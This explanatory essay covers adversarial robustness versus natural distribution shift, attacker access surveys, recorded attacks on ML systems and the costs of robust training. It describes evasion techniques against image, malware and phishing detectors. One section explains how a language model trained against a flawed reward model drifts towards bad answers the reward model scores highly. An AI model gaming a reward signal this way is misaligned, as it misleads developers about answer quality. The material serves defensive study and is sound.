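The argument's conclusion would be wrong if robust training also protected models against natural shift. Taori and colleagues tested this in 2020 by evaluating 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Of these models, 86 used a technique meant to improve robustness, such as robust training or specially altered training images.

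Robustness to adversarial attacks had almost no correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (−0.05), and robustness to image corruptions had only a weak one (0.24). Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6% to 7.5%. Another model trained on 300 times the usual amount of data showed no benefit.

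One exception was the video benchmarks, which test whether a model gives consistent answers on frames that look nearly the same to a person. Robustly trained models had positive effective robustness there, averaging 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. However, robustly trained versions of ResNet-50 were still 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the undefended version, because they started from much lower accuracy. On ImageNet-R, one robustly trained model with a modified architecture did gain 5.7 points in absolute accuracy.

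These models are old, but later results are mixed in much the same way. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) adapted a pre-trained image model to new tasks using seven methods, producing 231 models. On one dataset, ordinary accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 training steps, while accuracy under a PGD attack reached about 25% at around step 400 and then fell to about 10%. In separate tests, they trained models on one style of image and measured accuracy on others, which closely followed ordinary accuracy and showed no such decline. Li and colleagues suggest that different mechanisms produce the two kinds of robustness. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment doesn't identify the mechanisms.

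Robust training can also make models worse at handling natural shift. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung et al., 2026) tested 22 vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, including standard and robustly trained versions of CLIP, a widely used model. The robust versions had similar accuracy to standard CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs but did worse on ImageNet-A, at 34.17%. They also did worse on photographs of objects with misleading words stuck to them, an attack that needs only a pen and a sticker. Training against tiny pixel changes had apparently made them more vulnerable to this attack.

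*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that robust training of ResNet-50 helped with structural changes to images but not with changes in colour. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports that applying worst-case changes to a model's weights during training improves resistance to both attacks and natural shifts. It also found that these weight changes moved the model's internal representations of images in much the same way as natural shifts did.

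Some of the disagreement may come from which features the training data offers. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study a simple classifier with one core feature, which always goes with the correct label, and one spurious feature, which usually does. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ measure how easily each feature separates the two classes, and let $\tau$ be the weight the classifier gives to the spurious feature relative to the core one. Its accuracy is

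$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 \pm \tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1 + \tau^2 m_2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The plus sign applies to inputs on which the two features agree, and the minus sign to those on which they conflict.

If $\tau = 1$, $m_1 = 4$ and $m_2 = 1$, the classifier is right on 98.7% of inputs where the features agree and 91% of those where they conflict. If we swap $m_1$ and $m_2$, so that the spurious feature is the easier one, accuracy stays at 98.7% where the features agree but falls to 9% where they conflict. A test set in which the features nearly always agree would hardly distinguish the two cases.

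Wang, Pan and Wang then train a second classifier on adversarially altered data. With large alterations, it relies more on whichever feature is easier to learn, which helps under natural shift if that is the core feature and hurts if it is the spurious one. When the spurious correlation is only moderate, alterations limited by the $\ell_\infty$ norm help in a wide range of cases. The experiments used artificial data, and a developer rarely knows how separable the core and spurious features are in real images. Still, the analysis explains how robust training could help on one shift and hurt on another.

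Some systems face both a natural shift and an attacker, such as a face-recognition system moved to a building with different lighting. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, found that models trained to resist attacks on several kinds of images kept some of that resistance on a kind they had not seen. This is useful to a defender who already needs robust training, but it is not a reason to use robust training where nobody is attacking.

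### Small perturbations and random noise

Errors under attack and errors under natural shift are more closely related when the shift is random noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows that a model's error rate in noise can predict how much an attacker has to change an image to cause an error.

Suppose we add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in an image, and the model gets a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies wrong. If the model's decision boundary is flat, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

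$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, so the nearest error is at distance 0.23. This noise moves a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, by about $0.1\sqrt{3072} = 5.54$. The attacker therefore needs a change less than a twentieth as large as the noise. An attacker can put the whole change into the direction that leads to the boundary, while random noise is spread over thousands of directions, most of which make no difference.

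The decision boundaries of neural networks aren't flat, but Ford and colleagues found errors at roughly the distances the formula gives. A model that makes even occasional mistakes in noise should therefore have adversarial examples very close to ordinary images. Pushing the nearest error out to 0.5 in the example above would require cutting the error rate in noise from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10 million. An engineer who cares only about noisy sensors would rarely ask for such a low rate, but achieving it would also make the model harder to attack.

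Robust training improved accuracy under noise and blur, and training on noisy images gave some protection against attacks. But on images with fog or low contrast, both methods did much worse than ordinary training. On the most severe contrast test, the robustly trained model was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one.

Ford and colleagues also found a failure that is hard to classify as either adversarial or natural. A model trained on noisy images correctly classified 57% of very noisy photographs when they added the noise just before testing, but only 10% when the noisy photographs had been saved as compressed JPEG files. As in a typical adversarial attack, a change that people found hard to see sharply reduced the model's accuracy, but this change came from an ordinary file format.

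They recommend that researchers who propose a defence against attacks also test it on noise and other corruptions. Accuracy in noise is easy to measure, and the failed defences they examined did not improve it. The test could have exposed those defences before anyone designed an adaptive attack.

### Attacks as a bounded shift

There is also a formal link that doesn't depend on noise. Applying an attack to every input turns the original distribution $D$ into a new distribution $D'$, so an attack is itself a distribution shift. We can measure its size with the Wasserstein distance, or transport distance, which is the smallest average distance that inputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

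$$W(D, D') = \min_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma}\left[d(x,x')\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is a way of pairing inputs from $D$ with inputs from $D'$, and $d$ is the distance between the two members of a pair. If an attacker moves every input by at most $\epsilon$, the average distance is also at most $\epsilon$. Adversarial risk is the highest ordinary risk that any shift within this per-input limit can cause. A shift caused by weather or a worn lens can't raise the risk more than the attacker can if it stays within the same limit.

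A limit on the average allows more than a limit on each input. With an average limit of 1 and 100 images, an attacker could move every image by 1, or move ten images by 10 and leave the rest alone. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, prove a guarantee for this looser limit. Their method makes a small random change to each input before the model classifies it. If the change is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, then for any shift with $W(D,D') \le \epsilon$, accuracy changes by at most

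$$\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. With $\sigma = 1$, an average shift of 0.1 can cost at most 4 percentage points and an average shift of 0.5 at most 20. The guarantee is the same whether an attacker or the weather caused the shift.

A defender can use the guarantee only after choosing a suitable distance measure. A slight change in an image's colour balance alters every pixel, so Kumar and colleagues measure that shift by how much the colour settings change. Nobody has a comparable list of settings that would turn one hospital's X-rays into another's. Kumar and colleagues' measure also treats any change to an input's label as infinitely far. A hospital with a larger share of Covid patients would therefore fall outside the guarantee, even if its scanner were identical.

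Developers can also apply the attacker's method to natural changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training on the worst natural variation instead of the worst change to pixels. For street signs, the variation might be snow, rain or haze. The resulting classifiers did better than the alternatives in tests on images with more severe conditions, such as heavier snow. This approach avoids spending effort on changes only an attacker would make, but the developer has to know in advance which conditions to include.

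### Looking for worst cases without an attacker

The first step of the separation argument is that rare failures occur only as often as chance produces them, but for some systems that is too often. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion attempts. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the difference. Yet if a fleet of cars processes a billion images, the second system has a 63% chance of failing at least once.

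They argue that an adversarial search can find such failures when random testing can't. If a strong attacker can't make the system fail, that is good evidence that chance won't either. They give the example of a self-driving car's vision system, where worst-case testing makes sense even though real attackers may have little financial reason to interfere. Apart from safety, they see such testing as useful because adversarial examples reveal a large gap between human and machine vision that ordinary accuracy scores don't show.

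The value of this evidence depends on which inputs the search covers. If a search over small pixel changes finds no failures, the system could still fail when an overturned lorry is lying across the road. A failure that the search does find may be irrelevant, since an exact pattern of changes to 150,528 values might never arise by accident. Worst-case testing therefore helps most when the search covers conditions that could really occur, as in the training on snow and haze.

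### Malware that drifts towards the detector's mistakes

Malware changes over time, partly for ordinary reasons such as new operating system versions. Attackers cause much of the rest, but not always by altering a file to fool a particular model. Kaya (2023), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning Methods in Realistic Adversarial Settings*, studied detectors that learn from how programs behave in a sandbox, a controlled computer where a security company runs suspicious files. These detectors did badly on program behaviour from real users' machines. Kaya attributes this to distribution shift, which gives malware authors an advantage even if they don't deliberately change their programs.

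Attackers can also shift the distribution just by continuing to use the malware that evades detection. Suppose 1,000 families of malware are in circulation and the vendor's detector misses ten of them. Each month, attackers abandon half of the remaining families that the detector catches and keep using the ones it misses. After six months, about 15 of the detectable families remain, along with the ten it misses. The detector's error rate on malware families has risen from 1% to about 39%, though neither the detector nor any of the files has changed.

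Similarly, ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that this selection made the test hard for ResNet-50 and weaker models, but better models quickly closed the gap, gaining at least eight points of accuracy on ImageNet-A for every extra point on ordinary ImageNet. A vendor can therefore expect a retrained detector to recover much of its lost accuracy. But malware authors will then start selecting against the new detector, whereas the photographs in ImageNet-A stay the same.

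The vendor's records may show only a gradual fall in accuracy, which looks the same whether attackers or software updates caused it. Retraining on recent files is a reasonable response to both. However, a vendor that treats the whole decline as natural drift will probably underestimate how fast accuracy will fall next time, because attackers respond to each new detector. The vendor's threat model should therefore include attackers' ability to select files, even if they never compute a gradient.

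### A search with no attacker

A search for errors can also occur without a malicious person. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model trained to predict how people would rate an answer. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common.

Suppose the reward model gives a very high score to 1 bad answer in 10,000, perhaps because the answer is long and sounds confident. Someone who used the reward model only to check a few hundred ordinary answers would probably never see this fault. In a training run that scores a million similar answers, it would occur about 100 times. Training then makes that kind of answer more common, so it gets more high scores. The language model can end up producing mostly bad answers that the reward model rates highly.

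This process has no adversary, because nobody chooses inputs to make the reward model fail, and the change in the answers meets the definition of natural distribution shift. Yet the training process gets a score for every attempt and as many attempts as the developer can pay for, which is what a black-box attacker wants. It also resembles attacks that estimate a gradient from scores, because it tries random variations and moves towards those that score well.

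The separation argument fails here at its first step, the assumption that only an adversary would search for rare failures and repeat them. Any strong optimisation process can do both. Developers should therefore ask whether any process is using a model's outputs to search over its inputs, as well as whether anyone wants the model to fail. Several remedies resemble those for attacks. Developers can limit the search by stopping training early or by penalising the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They can also collect new human ratings of the answers that training produces and retrain the reward model on those ratings.

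### Errors and attacks in the EU AI Act

European law similarly distinguishes accidents from attacks. Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and explicitly mentions adversarial examples.

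In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) connect the term "robustness" in these provisions with what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, and "cybersecurity" with adversarial robustness. They note that both requirements concern resilience against disruptions to a system's performance. A provider therefore can't satisfy Article 15 by addressing only one of them.

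The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to the National Law Review's report that month. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The two paragraphs handle the simple cases well. A new scanner that causes errors in an X-ray model falls under the fourth paragraph, and a doctored X-ray from an intruder falls under the fifth. If a high-risk system went wrong because its developers had over-optimised it against a faulty reward model, the case would seem to belong under the fourth, since no third party was involved. But the provider might need methods from the security literature to find the fault, because tests on a random sample of inputs could easily miss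 it.

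## How often attackers have such access

The EU AI Act calls for measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". How often they are appropriate depends on how much access outsiders have to real systems. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry about this access.

### What practitioners reported

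The researchers recruited volunteers between April and July 2023 through social media, personal contacts and online communities for machine-learning engineers. Each respondent answered for a single project. About half worked on models already in use.

Of the respondents, 48.1% said outsiders could not query their model, 39.5% said they could, and the rest didn't answer. Only 4.1% let outsiders both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, which a white-box evasion attack requires, while 34.6% gave the access that a black-box attack needs.

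Grosse and colleagues also asked how many queries an outsider could make over the whole time the model was available. They compared the answers with the number of queries that attacks needed in eleven research papers.

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents | Papers whose attacks needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
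| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% (15.5% in the paper's text) | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

They conclude that access is mostly all or nothing, and that researchers have concentrated on query limits that companies rarely set. This is roughly right, since about 35% of the respondents who allowed any queries set no limit, 35% allowed fewer than 100, and 30% fell in between.

However, the mismatch matters less to defenders than to researchers. An attack that needs 500 queries works just as well on a system that allows a million. About 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries, which is enough for the attacks in ten of the eleven papers.

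Access did not correlate significantly with company size or with how much respondents knew about security. Grosse and colleagues suggest it may depend on the business model, the application or the industry. They also point out that a company with no query limit could easily add one. A company could also easily drop its limit, for example by turning an internal tool into a product.

### Who counted as an outsider

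The survey distinguished third parties from people "within a company", a group that included clients as well as employees. A malware author who buys an antivirus program is a client, so the vendor in our example could truthfully report that no third party had access to its shipped detector, even though anyone could buy a copy. The 4.1% figure is therefore a poor guide to products on public sale.

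The questions also covered only the access that companies knowingly give, so the answers leave out theft and reverse engineering. In the phone app studies described earlier, researchers extracted many models that developers had tried to hide. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that real exposure may be higher, because practitioners could report only the channels they knew about.

The survey has other weaknesses. Only 201 of the 271 respondents answered every question. Respondents chose to take part, and the reported margin of error of about 6% doesn't correct for that. Most worked for companies with headquarters in Europe or North America, and only 13.7%, or about 37 people, worked in cybersecurity, where attackers are most likely. The lowest option for queries in the published questionnaire is "fewer than 10", so some systems in the "none" row may allow a few attempts.

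Each project counts once, whether it has ten users or a billion, though an attacker choosing a target will care a great deal about the number of users.

The survey also predates much of today's AI use. In mid-2023 many companies had only begun to build products on hosted language models, and the researchers turned away people who worked only with systems such as ChatGPT. The results therefore provide little evidence about prompt injection or jailbreaks. A newer study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), interviewed industry professionals to find out whether their backgrounds affect how much they worry about attacks. Their level of concern does not show how much access outsiders have.

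### What phishers did instead

An attacker with access still has to decide how to use it. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, for evidence that criminals use the methods in research papers. They found no incident that came from an adversarial example in the research sense or from gradient calculations.

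They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot web pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing samples, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small number of the others and found tricks that phishers have used for decades. Such tricks can be as simple as leaving a bank's logo off a fake login page, which defeats a detector that identifies pages by their logos.

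The company's method of collecting these samples probably missed the most skilful attacks. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study involving three of the same researchers, explains how a detector of this kind sorts pages. The detector compares each page with the websites of the brands it tracks and calculates a confidence score for the page being an imitation. It blocks pages with a high score, treats those with a low score as harmless and sends those in the middle to a person. A successfully optimised phishing page would get a low score, so it would never reach the queue that the researchers studied.

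Crude phishing pages can still do harm. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people real phishing pages that had got past the detector's stricter threshold, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Participants easily recognised some of the pages, but others fooled nearly everyone, including IT experts.

In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose internals they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing, without gradients. The winners' total would fit within a daily quota of 500 queries, but an attack that uses few queries isn't necessarily quick. The winners were the last of the leading teams to submit and the third-placed team was the first, so a criminal in a hurry might prefer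 the method that uses more queries.

Researchers have mostly ignored the time people spend on an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Only three of the 88 gave the cost of an attack in money, and none counted the time people spent on it.

Some systems accept any input but reveal very little to the attacker. Facebook's spam filter has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods, and the early layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. The result is delayed and depends on several layers. A spammer may not know which layer caught a message, or even that a model was involved. The survey would probably class such a system as open to unlimited queries, but HopSkipJump would be very hard to run against it.

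Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence can be valuable even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. They don't claim to have shown that attackers never use gradients. They end their slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer "We cannot prove it (yet)".

The phishing cases are evidence of attackers' methods, from which we can infer little about their access. Skylight Cyber's researchers had the whole Cylance model on their own computer but computed no gradients, because adding text from a game was enough to fool it. A vendor can reasonably conclude from the phishing cases that it should test simple tricks first, but not that nobody will take its product apart.

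### Network intrusion detection

Gradient attacks look even less practical against network intrusion detectors, which search a network's traffic for signs of an attack. Many of these systems first reduce each connection to a list of numbers, such as how long it lasted and how many bytes went each way, and then classify those numbers. PGD changes the numbers, but an attacker can only send packets, and there may be no set of packets that produces the changed numbers. Sending more bytes may require more packets, for instance, and some of the numbers depend on how the victim's server replies.

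The attacker also tends to get little feedback, because the detector usually runs inside the victim's network and sends its alerts to the defenders. If the attacker's connection closes, they can't tell whether the detector, a firewall or an ordinary fault caused it.

These obstacles make an attack harder but don't rule it out. The attacker can add delays or padding to change the numbers within realistic limits, and can test the results on a surrogate trained on public traffic data. If the detector is a commercial product, the attacker may be able to buy it. When the vendor ships the same model to every customer, the attacker can then test on an exact copy of the target, as with antivirus software. If the detector is trained on each company's own traffic, the purchased copy will differ from the target, so the attack has to transfer.

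### Eight recorded or claimed attacks

Raff and colleagues instead reviewed attacks that others had described as real. Most came from a list kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. They dropped cases with no detailed independent account and attacks carried out entirely by hand. They then added some well-known papers that claimed to show practical attacks, bringing the total to eight cases.

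They considered six possible objections to each:

1. The attacker would have had an easier way to reach the same goal.
2. The attack wouldn't achieve what a real attacker wants.
3. Measures outside machine learning would largely prevent it.
4. It took place only in an academic setting, without the rest of a real system.
5. Academics carried it out under realistic conditions, but it isn't clear who would want to do it maliciously.
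6. Outsiders found it and told the victim, but nobody may have confirmed its use by criminals.

| Case | What happened | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance | Researchers disguised malware with harmless text | Reported by outsiders |
| Translation service | Researchers trained a copy on the service's answers | Academic setting; no clear attacker; goal not met |
| Face-recognition company | A badly configured server exposed its training data and code | Reported by outsiders |
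| Patterned hat | A printed sticker stopped a system from recognising the wearer | Academic setting; goal not met; easier route |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers copied the filter using data it left in emails, then attacked the copy | Goal not met; reported by outsiders |
| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters passed face checks with stolen photos and deepfakes, and obtained $77 million | Preventable by other means |
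| Search results | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its results, which Microsoft denied | None |
| Speaker verification | A sound played during speech made a system accept the wrong person | Academic setting; preventable by other means; goal not met |

The tax fraud is the only one of the eight cases in which criminals clearly profited from fooling a model. Raff and colleagues think fingerprints, or a cryptographic key issued in person, would have prevented much of it. The search case drew no objections, but it wasn't an evasion attack, and neither company needed machine learning for it.

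Some of Raff and colleagues' objections are weaker than others. They say themselves that an adversary has both the ability and a reason to carry out an attack reported by outsiders, so the fact that outsiders reported it hardly counts against its realism. Their reason for dismissing the copied translation model, that a thief would have to repeat the work over 5,000 times to cover every pair of languages, doesn't apply to a thief who wants one valuable pair. Their objection to the hat is more convincing, since a large printed pattern on someone's forehead is likely to attract a guard's attention.

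The review's eight cases also can't provide an estimate of how often attacks happen, because of how the review selected them. It leaves out attacks done entirely by hand, which removes many of the simple methods that Apruzzese and colleagues found in use, and it includes well-known academic papers, which makes unrealistic attacks look more common.

The review is more useful for showing where robust models would help. Raff and colleagues found them most effective in two situations. In one, an earlier breach has given attackers the model or its data, as could have happened at the face-recognition company. In the other, the vendor ships the model to users who can take it apart, as Cylance did. The evidence for each situation is a single case, but in both the attacker can work privately on the real model, which made the strongest attacks in earlier sections possible.

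If attackers steal a model in a breach, its robustness is only a second line of defence, because better ordinary security might have prevented the theft. But a vendor that sells its detector to the public can't avoid giving out copies.

### The easier attack

Much of the argument for assuming a weaker attacker is that attackers will choose the easiest way to get the result they want. If an easier attack gives the same result, blocking the harder one doesn't help the defender.

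Gilmer and colleagues made this argument about road signs. Researchers had worried that someone could put stickers on a stop sign designed to make a self-driving car misread it. Anyone who wants cars to miss the sign could knock it over instead. Carmakers already have to prepare for missing signs, since storms and careless drivers also bring them down.

Raff and colleagues give similar examples. Someone who wants to change a patient's cancer diagnosis could alter the scan to fool a model, but getting access to the scan unnoticed and altering it would take far more work than editing the medical record. A malware author can disguise a program's contents with a packer, a widely available tool that requires no machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a related remark by Konstantin Berlin, who leads AI work at the security company Sophos. He said that criminals spend less on optimising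 an adversarial example than on building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving a recognisable trace.

The argument works only if the easier attack can substitute for the harder one. Knocking over a stop sign affects one junction, and the next person to drive past can report it. A file that fools a shipped detector works on every customer's machine until the vendor notices. Packing a file takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but a detector can treat signs of packing as suspicious. An attacker who needs to remain unnoticed or to reach millions of machines may find the harder method worth the extra work.

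The easier attack may also be an adversarial example. A packed program, for instance, is an input designed to make a detector err, even if nobody computed a gradient to produce it. In that case, the vendor has reason to test a wider range of inputs instead of spending its whole budget on tiny changes to pixels or bytes, but little reason to ignore people who are trying to evade the detector.

### Attacks that nobody records

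An empty public database is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because an attack is recorded only if someone notices it, recognises that it exploited a model, and publishes an account. Suppose, using invented figures, that victims notice 10% of attacks, recognise 20% of those as attacks on a model, and publish half of those. Only 1% of all attacks would be recorded. If 100 independent attacks had taken place, there would still be about a 37% chance that the database contained none of them.

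There are signs that many companies would miss such an attack. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* describes an earlier study of 28 organisations in which most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their models. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents whether they could detect attacks, but the answers were too uninformative to use.

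Device access makes it harder to learn how attackers work, because a malware author who tests thousands of files on a disconnected computer leaves the vendor no record of the search. Investigators may later find the file that got through, but the file alone may not show whether its author used gradients, random changes or a lucky guess. Apruzzese and colleagues call for research on forensic methods to tell these apart.

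The low number of recorded attacks may also reflect how easy other crimes still are. Criminals who attack hospitals mostly use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Raff and colleagues think this explains why hospitals don't yet seem to suffer adversarial attacks on their models, which would take more effort for less reward. If hospitals became much better at stopping ransomware, adversarial attacks would become more attractive relative to it.

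Raff and colleagues accept this. They write that if a company improves only its ordinary security and its models' accuracy, an adversarial attack will eventually become the easiest way in. They therefore recommend that companies at least include robustness in their long-term plans. The attacks may also become easier if language models make security products quicker to take apart, as Elze reports.

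Some attackers can use difficult attacks even while easier ones still work. Raff and colleagues single out governments, because hostile states have the resources to try many methods at once. A state that can afford both kinds of attack may use the harder one as a backup, or save it for a target where the easier one would be noticed.

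## Weighing the cost of robustness against the chance of attack

A vendor that uses robust training usually accepts more mistakes on ordinary files every day in return for fewer mistakes if someone attacks. Whether this is a good trade depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do. Raff and colleagues give a simple cost model for deciding.

### The break-even point

Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost to robust training, and $p$ the share of all inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and an error on an attack costs $c_a$. The two models cost the same per input when

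$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

The left side represents the ordinary model, which gets a fraction $1-A$ of ordinary inputs wrong and fails under every attack. The right side represents the robust model, which has an error rate of $1-A+z$ on both ordinary inputs and attacks. Raff and colleagues assume in their text that the robust model defeats every attack, but their equation includes some errors under attack. The results below follow the equation.

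Write $r = c_a/c_n$ for the cost of an attack error relative to an ordinary one. Dividing by $c_n$ and cancelling the common terms leaves

$$r\,p\,(A-z) = (1-p)\,z$$

The left side is now what robust training saves on attacks, and the right side is what it costs in extra ordinary errors. Robust training pays when the left side is larger, which means

$$z < \frac{r\,p\,A}{1-p+r\,p}$$

Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. If all errors are equally harmful, $r=1$ and the limit is $0.01 \times 0.95$, or 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. If an attack error does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the limit rises to about 47.7 points. A malware detector at that limit would be right only 47.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random, so any robust model that a vendor would seriously consider meets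 this requirement.

The choice of $r$ therefore matters a great deal. Raff and colleagues give the example of a lender whose model approves a bad loan. An ordinary borrower may return the money, or a court may make them, but a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that won't cooperate, so the same mistake can cost orders of magnitude more.

Raff and colleagues also write that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate. Their equation implies the reverse, because the limit on $z$ rises with $A$. They assume that a robust model that often fails on ordinary inputs fails just as often on attacks.

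### Adding the cost of training

The first equation leaves out the cost of training. Let $D$ be the extra cost of training the robust model and $N$ the number of inputs it handles before the vendor replaces it. Robust training pays when the extra cost per input is less than the saving per input:

$$\frac{D}{N} < c_n\big[\,r\,p\,(A-z) - (1-p)\,z\,\big]$$

Raff and colleagues print a version that subtracts the robust model's errors on attacks from its costs instead of adding them, which conflicts with their first equation. With $r=1$, the condition above becomes $D/N < c_n(pA-z)$, which matches the result they state for that case.

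Estimates of $D$ vary widely. Raff and colleagues say that robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, give a rule of thumb that training against an attack of $k$ steps takes about $k$ times as long, because each step needs a gradient calculation. *Ignition Phase* (2025) measured a smaller difference on one graphics card, where a pass through the training data took 19.25 seconds with ordinary training and 123.85 seconds, or about 6.4 times as long, with robust training against a 20-step PGD attack. Using ordinary training for the first 10 to 30 of 100 passes cut the total time by 8% to 25%.

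Suppose a vendor's ordinary model costs $1,000 to train and an ordinary error costs $1. As before, the model is 95% accurate and 1% of files are attacks, but now $r=10$ and robust training loses 5 points of accuracy. Robust training then reduces the cost of errors by about 4 cents a file, or $405,000 if the model scans 10 million files before the vendor replaces it. At 6.4 times the ordinary training cost, robust training adds only $5,400, but at 1,000 times it adds $999,000 and the vendor loses money. A smaller company that scans 100,000 files would save $4,050, which is less than even the $5,400.

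### A defence that needed attackers 7.1% of the time

Gilmer and colleagues reproduced an earlier calculation from Kannan and colleagues' work on adversarial logit pairing. It used a robust model's measured accuracy under attack instead of assuming that the model is as accurate under attack as on ordinary inputs. Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to label an image and an adversarially altered copy correctly and to give them similar logits, the raw scores for each label.

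Let $g$ be the share of attacks that the defence stops and the ordinary model doesn't. The defence then breaks even when attacks make up this share of inputs:

$$p^* = \frac{z}{z + r\,g}$$

Raff and colleagues' model is the special case $g = A - z$. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues reported that under attack an undefended network classified 0.7% of images correctly, compared with 27.9% for logit pairing, so $g$ was 27.2 points. Counting all errors equally, Gilmer and colleagues concluded that the defence was worth using only if the assumed attacker was present at least 7.1% of the time. This threshold implies that logit pairing lowered ordinary accuracy by about 2.1 points. A more standard form of robust training was not the best choice at any attack rate, because its accuracy under attack was only 3.9%.

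The 7.1% figure depended on limiting the attack to ten steps. Later in 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps with the same perturbation limit in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The defence had made the loss surface bumpier, so the attack needed more steps to succeed.

At 0.6% rather than 27.9%, the defended network's accuracy under attack is no better than the 0.7% reported for the undefended one, so no attack rate justifies its lower accuracy on clean inputs. Even if we assume that the stronger attack would reduce the undefended network's accuracy to zero, $g$ is only 0.6 points, and attackers would have to supply about 78% of the inputs for the defense to break even.

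Engstrom and colleagues tested models released by Kannan and colleagues, who replied that their published results came from different, unreleased models. Engstrom and colleagues' result therefore may not apply to the original models. Still, a defender can't base a decision on models that nobody else has tested. Kannan and colleagues had also warned that their defences were not yet enough to secure a real system.

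### What robust training costs in accuracy

Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate the same design would have been with ordinary training, so readers can't calculate $z$. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares nearly all of its 186 robust image classifiers with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The first two columns of figures below are its averages. The last two apply the formula for $p^*$, assuming that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds.

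| Test and perturbation limit | Accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy under attack | Break-even attack rate, $r=1$ | Break-even attack rate, $r=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 3.50 | 76.36% | 4.4% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 7.59 | 53.44% | 12.4% | 0.14% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 8.52 | 46.69% | 15.4% | 0.18% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 17.47 | 32.12% | 35.2% | 0.54% |

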